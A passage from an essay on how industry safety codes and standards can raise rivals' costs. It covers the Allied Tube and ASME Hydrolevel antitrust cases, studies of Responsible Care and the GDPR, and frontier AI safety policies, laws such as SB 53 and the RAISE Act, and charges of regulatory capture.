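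The effect on total advertising time and prices is harder to isolate. In 1984 the FCC dropped its own guidelines on how much advertising stations could carry, so a later increase in commercials could have resulted from that decision instead. Cable was also drawing viewers away from broadcast stations, which affected what advertisers would pay. Greene also observed that there was no evidence of every subscriber using all the time the code allowed. Removing the cap would have changed little for stations below it.

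The comparisons Greene proposed for the trial would have been more informative, because stations inside and outside the code faced the same FCC policy and economy. They would still have needed care, since the stations outside had smaller audiences and might have followed the code without subscribing. The case settled, so neither side had to make these comparisons in court. The two-product rule clearly forced some advertisers to buy more time than they wanted, but the case did not establish how much the limits on advertising minutes raised prices.

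## Product safety standards used against rival products

Two disputes over safety standards, one about electrical tubing and the other about boiler controls, went before juries and then reached the Supreme Court, unlike the broadcasters' case. Their records show in unusual detail how firms used a safety rule against a competitor. Lawmakers mattered because they copied the private standards into law, so government inspectors enforced them against firms that had never agreed to them. Neither dispute grew out of a threat of legislation.

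### How steel makers kept plastic out of the electrical code

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through the walls and floors of a building. In 1980 nearly all of it was steel, and Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest American producer. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, wanted to sell conduit made of PVC, a plastic. It claimed that PVC bent more easily than steel, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. Allied stressed that PVC could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and both sides accepted at trial that this concern had an objective basis.

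Carlon needed approval in the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, revised every three years. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and 19 other states had adopted it with only minor changes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) notes that testing laboratories normally would not certify a product that fell outside the code, many insurers would not cover a building that contained one, and many contractors and distributors would not handle such products.

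The association had a safeguard against capture. A panel of technical experts reviewed each proposal first, and no single interest could hold more than a third of the panel's seats, according to the Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the appeal decision in the same dispute. Carlon applied in September 1978. The panel rejected PVC at first, then approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations.

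The proposal then went to the association's annual meeting in Boston in May 1980, where a simple majority of the members present could defeat it. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. The steel makers spent more than $100,000 to have 230 people join the association and vote against PVC. Allied brought 155 of them, including employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a national sales director.

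Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to coordinate their votes. Few of the recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The meeting sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favored PVC by 390 to 164.

Only four Carlon employees were due to attend. Around April 18, Carlon discovered that members could send a proposal back from the floor. By then it was too late to enroll new voters of its own, but it did ask plastics makers and fire marshals for support. Carlon appealed the vote to the association's board, which found that the steel makers had circumvented the rules without violating them and let the vote stand.

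### The verdict and what it left out

Indian Head sued in 1981. Allied conceded at trial that it had conspired with other steel companies to keep PVC out of the code and that it had a financial interest in doing so. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that PVC was unsafe. It still held Allied liable under the rule of reason, finding that packing the meeting had harmed competition and that Allied could have expressed its opposition in less restrictive ways. The jury awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

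The award compensated Carlon only for the stigma of lacking approval in places where the law allowed PVC. Allied had used that stigma in its marketing. Carlon did not claim for sales it lost because governments wrote the 1981 code into law, though Allied itself argued that those laws caused most of the effect on competition. Firms are generally immune from liability for harm that results from valid government action, so a company that manipulates a standard may never have to pay for most of the damage.

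The association approved PVC for buildings of less than three stories in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The packed meeting may have delayed Carlon by three years in low buildings and six in taller ones. Both delays would exceed the two years within which American merger guidelines later expected entry to occur. The approvals do not prove that the steel makers were wrong about fumes in 1980, since the evidence may have improved after that.

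### Why lobbying immunity did not protect Allied

Antitrust law lets American firms jointly lobby the government even if they hope to destroy a competitor. The Supreme Court established this immunity in *Noerr* (1961), where railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws to hamper truckers. In *Pennington*, the dispute over coal miners' wages, it applied the same principle to large mine owners and union officials who lobbied the Secretary of Labor. The trial judge set aside the verdict against Allied on this ground, reasoning that the fire association was "akin to a legislature" because so many governments copied its code.

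The appeals court restored the verdict, and in June 1988 the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan accepted that Allied had genuinely wanted to influence governments. But he pointed out that if this were enough for immunity, competitors could fix a price and claim immunity because they hoped the government would adopt it as an official rate. Immunity therefore had to depend on the context and nature of the firms' conduct.

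Allied had acted inside a private association whose members did not answer to the public and, in many cases, had a financial stake in the result. It had also gone beyond persuasion by recruiting the people who cast the deciding votes. The association included makers, distributors and users of conduit, so Brennan considered their agreement to leave PVC out of the code partly an agreement not to trade in it. Allied could still lobby any state government or argue its scientific evidence before a nonpartisan standards body.

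Justice Byron White, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor, warned in dissent that the ruling would discourage the people who knew most about a product, usually those who made or sold it, from helping to write its standard. If Allied had won by honest argument alone, Carlon would have suffered the same loss and might have sued anyway. Brennan replied that the decision applied only to interested parties who exercise decision-making power, but White thought every standards organization at the time included such parties.

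White's concern is partly justified, because defending an antitrust suit is expensive even for a firm that wins. But losing immunity does not make a vote illegal, since the plaintiff still has to show that the conduct did more harm than good.

### A letter about boiler safety

Forty-six states had adopted the boiler code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members. A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so the code required a device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades.

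Hydrolevel entered the market in the mid-1960s with a probe fixed in the side of the boiler. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, which can briefly expose a probe even when there is plenty of water, so Hydrolevel's device had a short delay before it cut off the fuel. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won Brooklyn Union Gas as a customer, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin worded the question to draw a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller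 executive sent it.

ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who answered a question he had helped write. He treated his reply as "unofficial," so he did not have to submit it to the rest of the subcommittee. A staff member signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on ASME's letterhead on April 29, 1971.

According to the reply, a device with a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This does not follow from the code, because the device can be placed higher. If the water falls one inch a minute and the probe is one inch above the legal limit, a device with a 30-second delay would still cut off the fuel while the water was half an inch above the limit.

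McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed to meet the code. Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 it demanded a correction. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it took up the complaint. In June, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

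The letter was a nearly perfect example of raising a rival's costs, since it cost McDonnell & Miller almost nothing and required no change to the code. In a 1973 memo, a company executive recommended keeping James on, citing his "efforts and skill in influencing the various code making bodies." The executive called this a planned strategy and pointed to the company's market share of more than 70 percent. He may have exaggerated to support a colleague, and the company had other advantages after decades in the market. But the memo shows that someone in management valued James's committee work as a commercial asset.

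McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000. Hardin's employer, an insurance company with the same corporate owner, settled for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The trial court entered a judgment of more than $7 million, which an appeals court found excessive and sent back for recalculation. In May 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability, six to three. It reasoned that Hardin's letter was influential because it carried ASME's reputation, and that only ASME could supervise everyone who spoke in its name.

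Justice Lewis Powell objected that ASME had gained nothing from the fraud and received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. But ASME had already adopted a fairly simple remedy after the affair, which was to publish all written technical inquiries about its codes along with its answers, so that other engineers could spot a bad answer.

### Refusing the stamp or the seal

ASME could also exclude a product that met its code, because it controlled the stamp that certified compliance and many large industrial buyers insisted on that stamp. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1970) accused ASME and a national association of boiler inspectors of refusing their stamps to every manufacturer outside the United States and Canada, including many that could meet the technical requirements. Seven of the nine members of the boiler committee's executive group worked for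 domestic manufacturers, their suppliers or insurers that did business with them.

ASME and the inspectors settled without admitting wrongdoing. In September 1972, a federal court in New York ordered them to inspect foreign factories by the same standards and at the same rates as domestic ones, and to give written reasons whenever they turned down a foreign applicant. The order did not change ASME's rules for domestic manufacturers. Hardin had sent his letter about Hydrolevel nine months after the government filed its complaint, so a pending antitrust suit over the boiler stamp had not deterred him.

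Radiant Burners, a heater manufacturer, had brought a similar complaint against the American Gas Association, which tested gas burners and put a seal on those it approved. Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that the tests followed no objective standard and that its competitors and two gas utilities had representatives on the committee that granted approval. It also alleged that utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. This would have been an unusually effective way to exclude a product, since customers cannot use a gas burner without gas.

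The lower courts dismissed the suit, partly because Radiant Burners had not alleged enough harm to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), holding that a joint refusal to supply gas could violate the Sherman Act even without such a showing. The Court ruled only on the company's allegations, so the decision is not evidence that the tests were biased. But it shows that competitors face more legal risk when they jointly enforce a standard than when they merely agree on one, a distinction the Court repeated in *Allied Tube*.

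### When safety is not a defense

Allied's safety argument was about a product, whereas in 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers cited safety to defend its ban on competitive bidding. It claimed that bidding would produce deceptively low prices and tempt engineers to do inferior work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because courts applying the rule of reason consider how a restraint affects competition, not whether competition is desirable.

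The engineers could have tried to protect the public without restricting price competition. For example, a minimum strength standard for floor beams would rule out dangerous designs while still letting engineers compete on price to supply safe ones. The bidding ban applied just as much to engineers who did excellent work.

A group of Indiana dentists lost their case in 1986 for similar reasons. They had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would use them to deny adequate treatment. Debra Valentine, then general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), later suggested in a speech that the dentists would have had a better chance with rules about what counts as good or bad dental practice.

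The principle may be less absolute than it sounds. Pitofsky cites the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda's remark that the Court might have written a somewhat different opinion if it had believed that bidding would make buildings collapse on their occupants. Pitofsky thought courts should be skeptical of safety defenses but should still consider them. That was his personal view as an enforcer and does not change the Court's holding.

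### What makes a standard lawful

In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court expressly declined to set out full rules of liability for standards bodies. It did explain that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. In practice this favors open membership, balanced voting, published technical criteria and a fair appeal, and the two cases show how each of these can fail.

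| Safeguard | Electrical code, 1980 | Boiler code, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Membership was open enough for 230 recruits to join | ASME had 90,000 members, but one chairman wrote the reply |
| Balanced voting | The expert panel limited each interest to a third of the seats; the annual meeting had no limit | The subcommittee did not vote on the letter |
| Published technical criteria | The recruits gave no technical reasons for their votes | ASME published the code but did not yet publish its interpretations |
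| Appeal | The board let the vote stand because nobody had broken a rule | The complaint went to a subcommittee that James chaired |

Open membership can make matters worse if votes are not balanced. Carlon won before a panel that limited each interest's representation, but lost at a meeting that almost anyone could join. An appeal also helps little if the people hearing it consider only whether the winners followed the rules, or if one of them works for a competitor.

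These safeguards need not be expensive. Pitofsky suggested that an association should at least show a reasonable link between its decision and the purpose of its rules, and give the firm it may exclude a chance to rebut its reasons. He observed that associations had lost only in cases involving serious abuses of process. However, an association's procedures alone neither prove nor rule out a violation.

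Courts also consider how much power the standard has. Valentine drew three questions from the Indiana dentists case: whether the members' economic interests are alike, whether compliance is mandatory, and whether the members together have market power. The electrical code could shut a product out of the market because so many governments, insurers and contractors relied on it, even though it looked harmless on all three questions. The fire association had a diverse membership, and its code was officially only advisory. The same issue could arise with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create.

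### Standards that help entrants

The power that makes a standard dangerous can also help a newcomer. Valentine explained that a shared minimum standard of quality gives buyers a reason to trust unfamiliar products and suppliers. Compatibility standards also help smaller firms, because customers can use a new company's product with equipment they already own.

If 200 city inspectors each required a separate $5,000 test for a new kind of conduit, its manufacturer would have to spend $1 million to sell in every city. If they all accepted one $100,000 national test instead, the manufacturer would save $900,000. An established maker of steel conduit that already has its approvals would save nothing, so in this example the standard lowers the entrant's costs more than the incumbent's. Carlon submitted a private testing laboratory's report with its proposal, and after 1987 the electrical code that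 had excluded its product required inspectors to accept it.

Valentine also saw little antitrust risk in an association publishing the names of firms that ignore its voluntary guidelines, because any lost sales would result from the choices of informed buyers. But buyers are better informed only if the association reached its judgment honestly. *Allied Tube* suggests this limit, because the jury compensated Carlon for the same kind of harm to its reputation.

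In comments on a plan for registering internet domain names, FTC staff said they expected standards to be efficient and fair if standardization brings a net benefit overall, each participant gains more than it spends, and nobody has a vested interest in a particular standard. The steel makers plainly had such an interest.

Most standards probably do far more good than harm. Pitofsky put the number of voluntary safety and quality standards in the tens of thousands, and only a few have led to judgments like those against Allied and ASME. But court cases are a poor measure of how often abuse occurs, because abuse can stay hidden. James's part in drafting the boiler inquiry did not come out for almost four years, until he testified before a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. An internal investigation before then had cleared everyone at ASME.

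## Chemicals and online privacy: two cases with measured effects

Court records can show how a firm used a standard against one rival, but they seldom show how a code affected a whole market. To measure that, a researcher needs data from before and after the code, and similar firms that the code did not cover. Clean comparisons are hard to find. The comics code arrived during a glut, and the film studios lost their theaters while television was drawing audiences away. When a code covers a whole industry, there are also no outsiders to compare with its members.

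Economists have come closer to such a measurement for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, and for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law that limits what companies may do with personal data.

### A code without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after the gas leak at Bhopal. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The association required all of its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, to adopt the program. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and a plan to use less office paper could have counted.

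Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grade. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the program, but it expelled nobody for doing so in the program's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, since it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

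*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether such a code changes what companies do. American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the federal government since 1987, so the data predate the program and include companies that never joined. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and ran about a third of the facilities.

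King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally release in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

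Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. King and Lenox had expected this, because membership could shelter a poor performer from criticism. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores also improved more slowly than outsiders'. Compared with the years before the program, the average outsider's yearly cut in emissions was about 11 percentage points larger after 1990, while the average member's was about 2 points larger.

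There is stronger evidence that the program did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox compared each company's scores only with its own scores in other years, the difference between members and outsiders was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990.

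The study did not measure prices or entry, and the members' slow progress does not by itself rule out a barrier, since incumbents would prefer a code that costs them nothing. The program's lack of a gatekeeper is better evidence against exclusion. Nonmembers went on running about two-thirds of the facilities, and nothing in the program required anyone to refuse their chemicals. The program also could not discipline its own members, so it was probably too weak to exclude other firms.

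Responsible Care might still have burdened nonmembers in milder ways. Members were supposed to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, and could have used those audits to screen out small firms. King and Lenox also suggested that the program may have drawn public attention to nonmembers and pushed them to clean up faster. If so, the code raised nonmembers' costs without excluding them, but they may have improved for unrelated reasons.

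Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from outsiders in ways the data do not record. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this problem by using factors that influence whether a parent company joins but do not otherwise affect its plants' pollution. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite this study, along with King and Lenox's, as evidence that voluntary programs can be counterproductive, but also cite research that found such programs quite effective.

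These studies describe the program's early years. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that effective programs depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

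The nuclear power industry already had a stronger system. Its own institute assessed plants and twice gave its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But outside checks can make a code a more effective barrier to entry, because an audit costs a small firm more in proportion to its sales than it costs a large one.

### A privacy law and the market for web services

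Unlike Responsible Care, the GDPR had penalties, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU passed it in April 2016, and it became enforceable on May 25, 2018. It covers companies outside the EU if they target people who live there.

Websites hire outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and many of these vendors handle visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made their visits appear to come from France.

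A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the drop came within about two days of the deadline, which makes an unrelated cause unlikely. Sites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

The share of sites that used Google's advertising platform still fell from 62.8 to 57.2 percent, a drop of about 9 percent. But the average site's number of advertising vendors fell by 24 percent, so Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent.

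Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares. On this scale, two equal firms score 5,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The score rose from 146 to 171 for all vendors and from 348 to 436 for advertising vendors. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen slightly. Most of the rise had disappeared by the end of the year, though advertising remained somewhat more concentrated than before the deadline.

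| Change from just before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | −15% | About 0% |
| Advertising vendors per site | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration, advertising | +25% | +6% |

Weak enforcement may explain the rebound, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Sites had also been adding vendors for years and might have kept adding them without the law. Johnson and colleagues found further drops in vendor use and rises in concentration around two later events, in 2020 and 2021, that put pressure on sites to comply.

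Concentration rose by about the same amount on sites with and without a tool for requesting consent, so Google's advantage under the law doesn't seem to have come from visitors being readier to consent to a name they knew. The sites themselves seem to have chosen large vendors, perhaps because they thought these offered better service or less legal risk. If so, the sites acted as gatekeepers, and a small vendor could lose business even if complying cost it very little.

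The study's main weakness is that it lacks a proper comparison group, because many sites outside the EU also changed their behavior. It also has only one scan from before the deadline, and it counts links rather than prices or revenue. Still, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, and they too found that concentration rose and that sites not bound by the law also reduced their connections to vendors.

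### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines entry directly, using quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to fewer than 2 million a year later. The apps that left had few users, with an average combined market share of 3.3 percent, so their departure probably mattered little to consumers.

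The drop in new apps was more serious. Entry fell by 47 percent after the law took effect and remained low in 2020. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, so the law seems to have prevented successful apps at nearly the same rate as unsuccessful ones. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, higher costs would mostly have discouraged the failures. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand to estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by about a third. This estimate leaves out any value of better privacy that consumers do not notice.

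They also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers suggest that the law caused some exits and deterred some entry, but they cannot show that it caused most of the decline.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attribute most of the exits to Google. In December 2017 Google announced new technical requirements for apps, then removed those that developers had not updated. Its store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, shrank by only about a tenth in the quarters after the law. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) makes the same objection, and its subtitle calls the question nearly impossible to study without the platforms' own data.

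Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies but concluded that the changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. They do not seem to have taken account of the December 2017 announcement. They also found that in the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU. They took this as a sign that the law's effects had spread around the world, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern.

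The result on entry is stronger than the one on exits, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. The decline began before May 2018 on both platforms, which may mean that developers were anticipating the law or that the app business was slowing down anyway. The law probably reduced entry, but it is uncertain how much of the 47 percent drop it caused, and the figure for exits is likely too high.

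### Comparing a code with the law it displaces

The GDPR studies suggest that a binding law can favor incumbents even if they did not write it. If an industry code prevented a law, it is therefore fairer to compare the code with that law, not just with a market with no rules.

Suppose 100 companies a year would enter a market without rules, 80 would enter under a code and 55 under the law that the code prevented. Under the code, 20 fewer companies enter than with no rules, but 25 more than under the law. If the law had an even chance of passing without the code, about 78 companies would be expected to enter, so the code would make almost no difference. But lawmakers can exempt small firms, as some AI laws do. If 95 companies would have entered under such a law, the code would reduce entry by 15.

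The advertising limits that the FCC dropped in 1964 would have bound every station, so stations outside the broadcasters' code were probably better off with the code than with the rules it displaced. New York passed a comics law despite the comics code. The chemical association had long tried to protect its members from government intervention, but nobody has established which law, if any, Responsible Care prevented.

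The comparison also has to include what the public gains. About 50 percent of apps launched before the GDPR asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, compared with about 44 percent of those launched afterward, although part of that decline continued an earlier trend. Responsible Care produced no measurable extra improvement among its members. A code like that may keep the market open to entrants but still leave the public worse off overall if it displaces a law that works.

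### Limits of the comparison with AI

The chemical studies may understate how well a code could work among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. King and Lenox thought the nuclear industry's code worked partly because it covered fewer companies and a regulator backed it. Frontier developers are also few, so they could find it easier to watch and pressure one another than 1,500 chemical companies did. But the results would be harder to measure. Factories report their emissions every year, whereas the severe accidents that AI safety policies try to prevent would be rare, and a year without one would be little evidence of whether a policy works.

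The app study may overstate how much compliance costs would reduce entry into frontier AI. A small developer can launch an app cheaply and drop it if a new rule costs too much. Training a frontier model costs far more, so the same legal bill would deter fewer companies. Small firms that build products on other companies' models are more like app developers, and rules that applied to them could have a similar effect on entry.

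The websites' preference for Google may be a closer parallel for frontier AI. A bank or hospital that is unsure which AI model would satisfy a regulator could choose a well-known developer to be safe, even if a smaller one met the same standard.

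## Frontier AI: company safety policies and the laws built on them

Frontier developers began making public safety promises while governments were deciding whether to regulate them. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, told the White House that they would have new models tested before release, partly by outside experts. OpenAI was then calling for licenses for powerful models, and the European Union was hurriedly rewriting its AI Act to cover them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

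That September a developer published the first frontier safety policy, a document setting out which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do about them. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

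Most of the policies follow an if-then pattern. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, the company had to strengthen its safeguards if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. All twelve policies describe limits on how people can use a risky model, and eleven describe how to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

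Each company writes its own policy and judges whether it has followed it. The Seoul commitments, which the companies made together, are therefore closer to an industry code than any single policy is. Neither has a gatekeeper, so a developer that ignores both can still sell its models. The policies can't be very expensive to write, since the twelve companies include Magic and Cohere, which are far smaller than Google. Companies also have wide freedom to choose what to cover. Cohere's policy, for example, concentrates on risks such as malware and illegal discrimination instead of catastrophes.

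### How similar duties became law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

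Lawmakers base the size thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and on the company's revenue or spending.

| Rule | Training operations | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| EU code of practice | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the European Commission | None |
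| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

The last row comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In California, only developers that meet the revenue test have to publish a safety framework. Smaller developers above the computing threshold still have to publish a shorter report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents.

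CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing company practices became law. Lawmakers in California and New York removed a duty to hire outside evaluators, though Illinois kept one in its law, SB 315. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The statement was meant to reassure lawmakers, but it also supports the critics' case, because any new cost would fall on firms that did not already follow those practices.

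### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* (Kahn, 2026) explains his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which eliminates start-ups and open-weight models as competitors.

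Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, made a broader complaint in September 2026, more about political influence than compliance costs. He called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy." According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, he was objecting to people close to the two companies who fund groups that campaign for stricter rules.

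Both men have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), and venture capitalists profit when start-ups grow. Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic, so he would profit from the success of the company he was criticizing, but he also runs a firm that backs many other technology companies. Anthropic would gain if its competitors had to spend more on safety.

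Large companies have used the start-up argument too. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom, urging him not to approve rules that might drive AI start-ups out of California, according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. The letter did not mention SB 53, which exempted most start-ups. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly. If SB 53 had protected incumbents in general, more of them would probably have supported it. Anthropic may have expected an advantage that the others did not, or believed in the bill.

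Scholars make the charge more cautiously. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organizations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The reasons, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarizes them, are that the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions make capture more likely but do not show that it has happened.

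Other researchers use "regulatory capture" for nearly the opposite problem, in which companies weaken or prevent regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 ways of influencing policy in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The companies' most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. The study also describes a political fund, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* were also worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all.

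The count of 249 is weak evidence of how common capture is. Birhane and colleagues chose articles about AI regulation, and two readers working separately labeled exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences. But the study shows that Sacks's charge covers only one kind of influence, since an industry that keeps rules weak may harm the public without keeping any competitor out.

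### What compliance would cost

Sacks's version of the charge holds only if compliance is expensive for competitors. Public estimates of the yearly cost of testing, reporting and audits are scarce, so suppose it is $10 million. That would pay for 20 specialists at $300,000 each and leave $4 million for outside testing and an audit.

Training costs can be estimated from the thresholds. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, and a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

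| Comparison | Amount | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly revenue at its August 2026 rate | $65 billion | 0.015% |
| Research spending at the threshold in Anthropic's proposal | $1 billion | 1% |
| Revenue at the SB 53 threshold | $500 million | 2% |
| One training run of 10²⁶ operations | $139 million | 7% |
| One training run of 10²⁵ operations | $14 million | 72% |
| Yearly budget of a small developer | $5 million | 200% |

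Compliance costs are more than a hundred times larger, as a share of revenue, for a company at the SB 53 threshold than for Anthropic, which is the pattern the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. But a cost of 2 percent of revenue is unlikely to decide whether a company tries to build a frontier model, which now takes billions of dollars in capital, according to WIRED. An entrant that expected to earn $200 million over five years before compliance costs would still have $150 million after them. Compliance would have to cost more than $40 million a year to keep it out.

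A developer with a $5 million budget can't afford to train a model above any of the thresholds, so it wouldn't face the serious barrier shown in the last row. The 10²⁵ row is more worrying because the EU's rules have no revenue test, so a company that spent $14 million on training could face a compliance bill almost as large. Its bill would probably be lower, because it would have fewer models to test than a large developer. It could also avoid the duties by not offering the model in Europe, but it would lose those customers.

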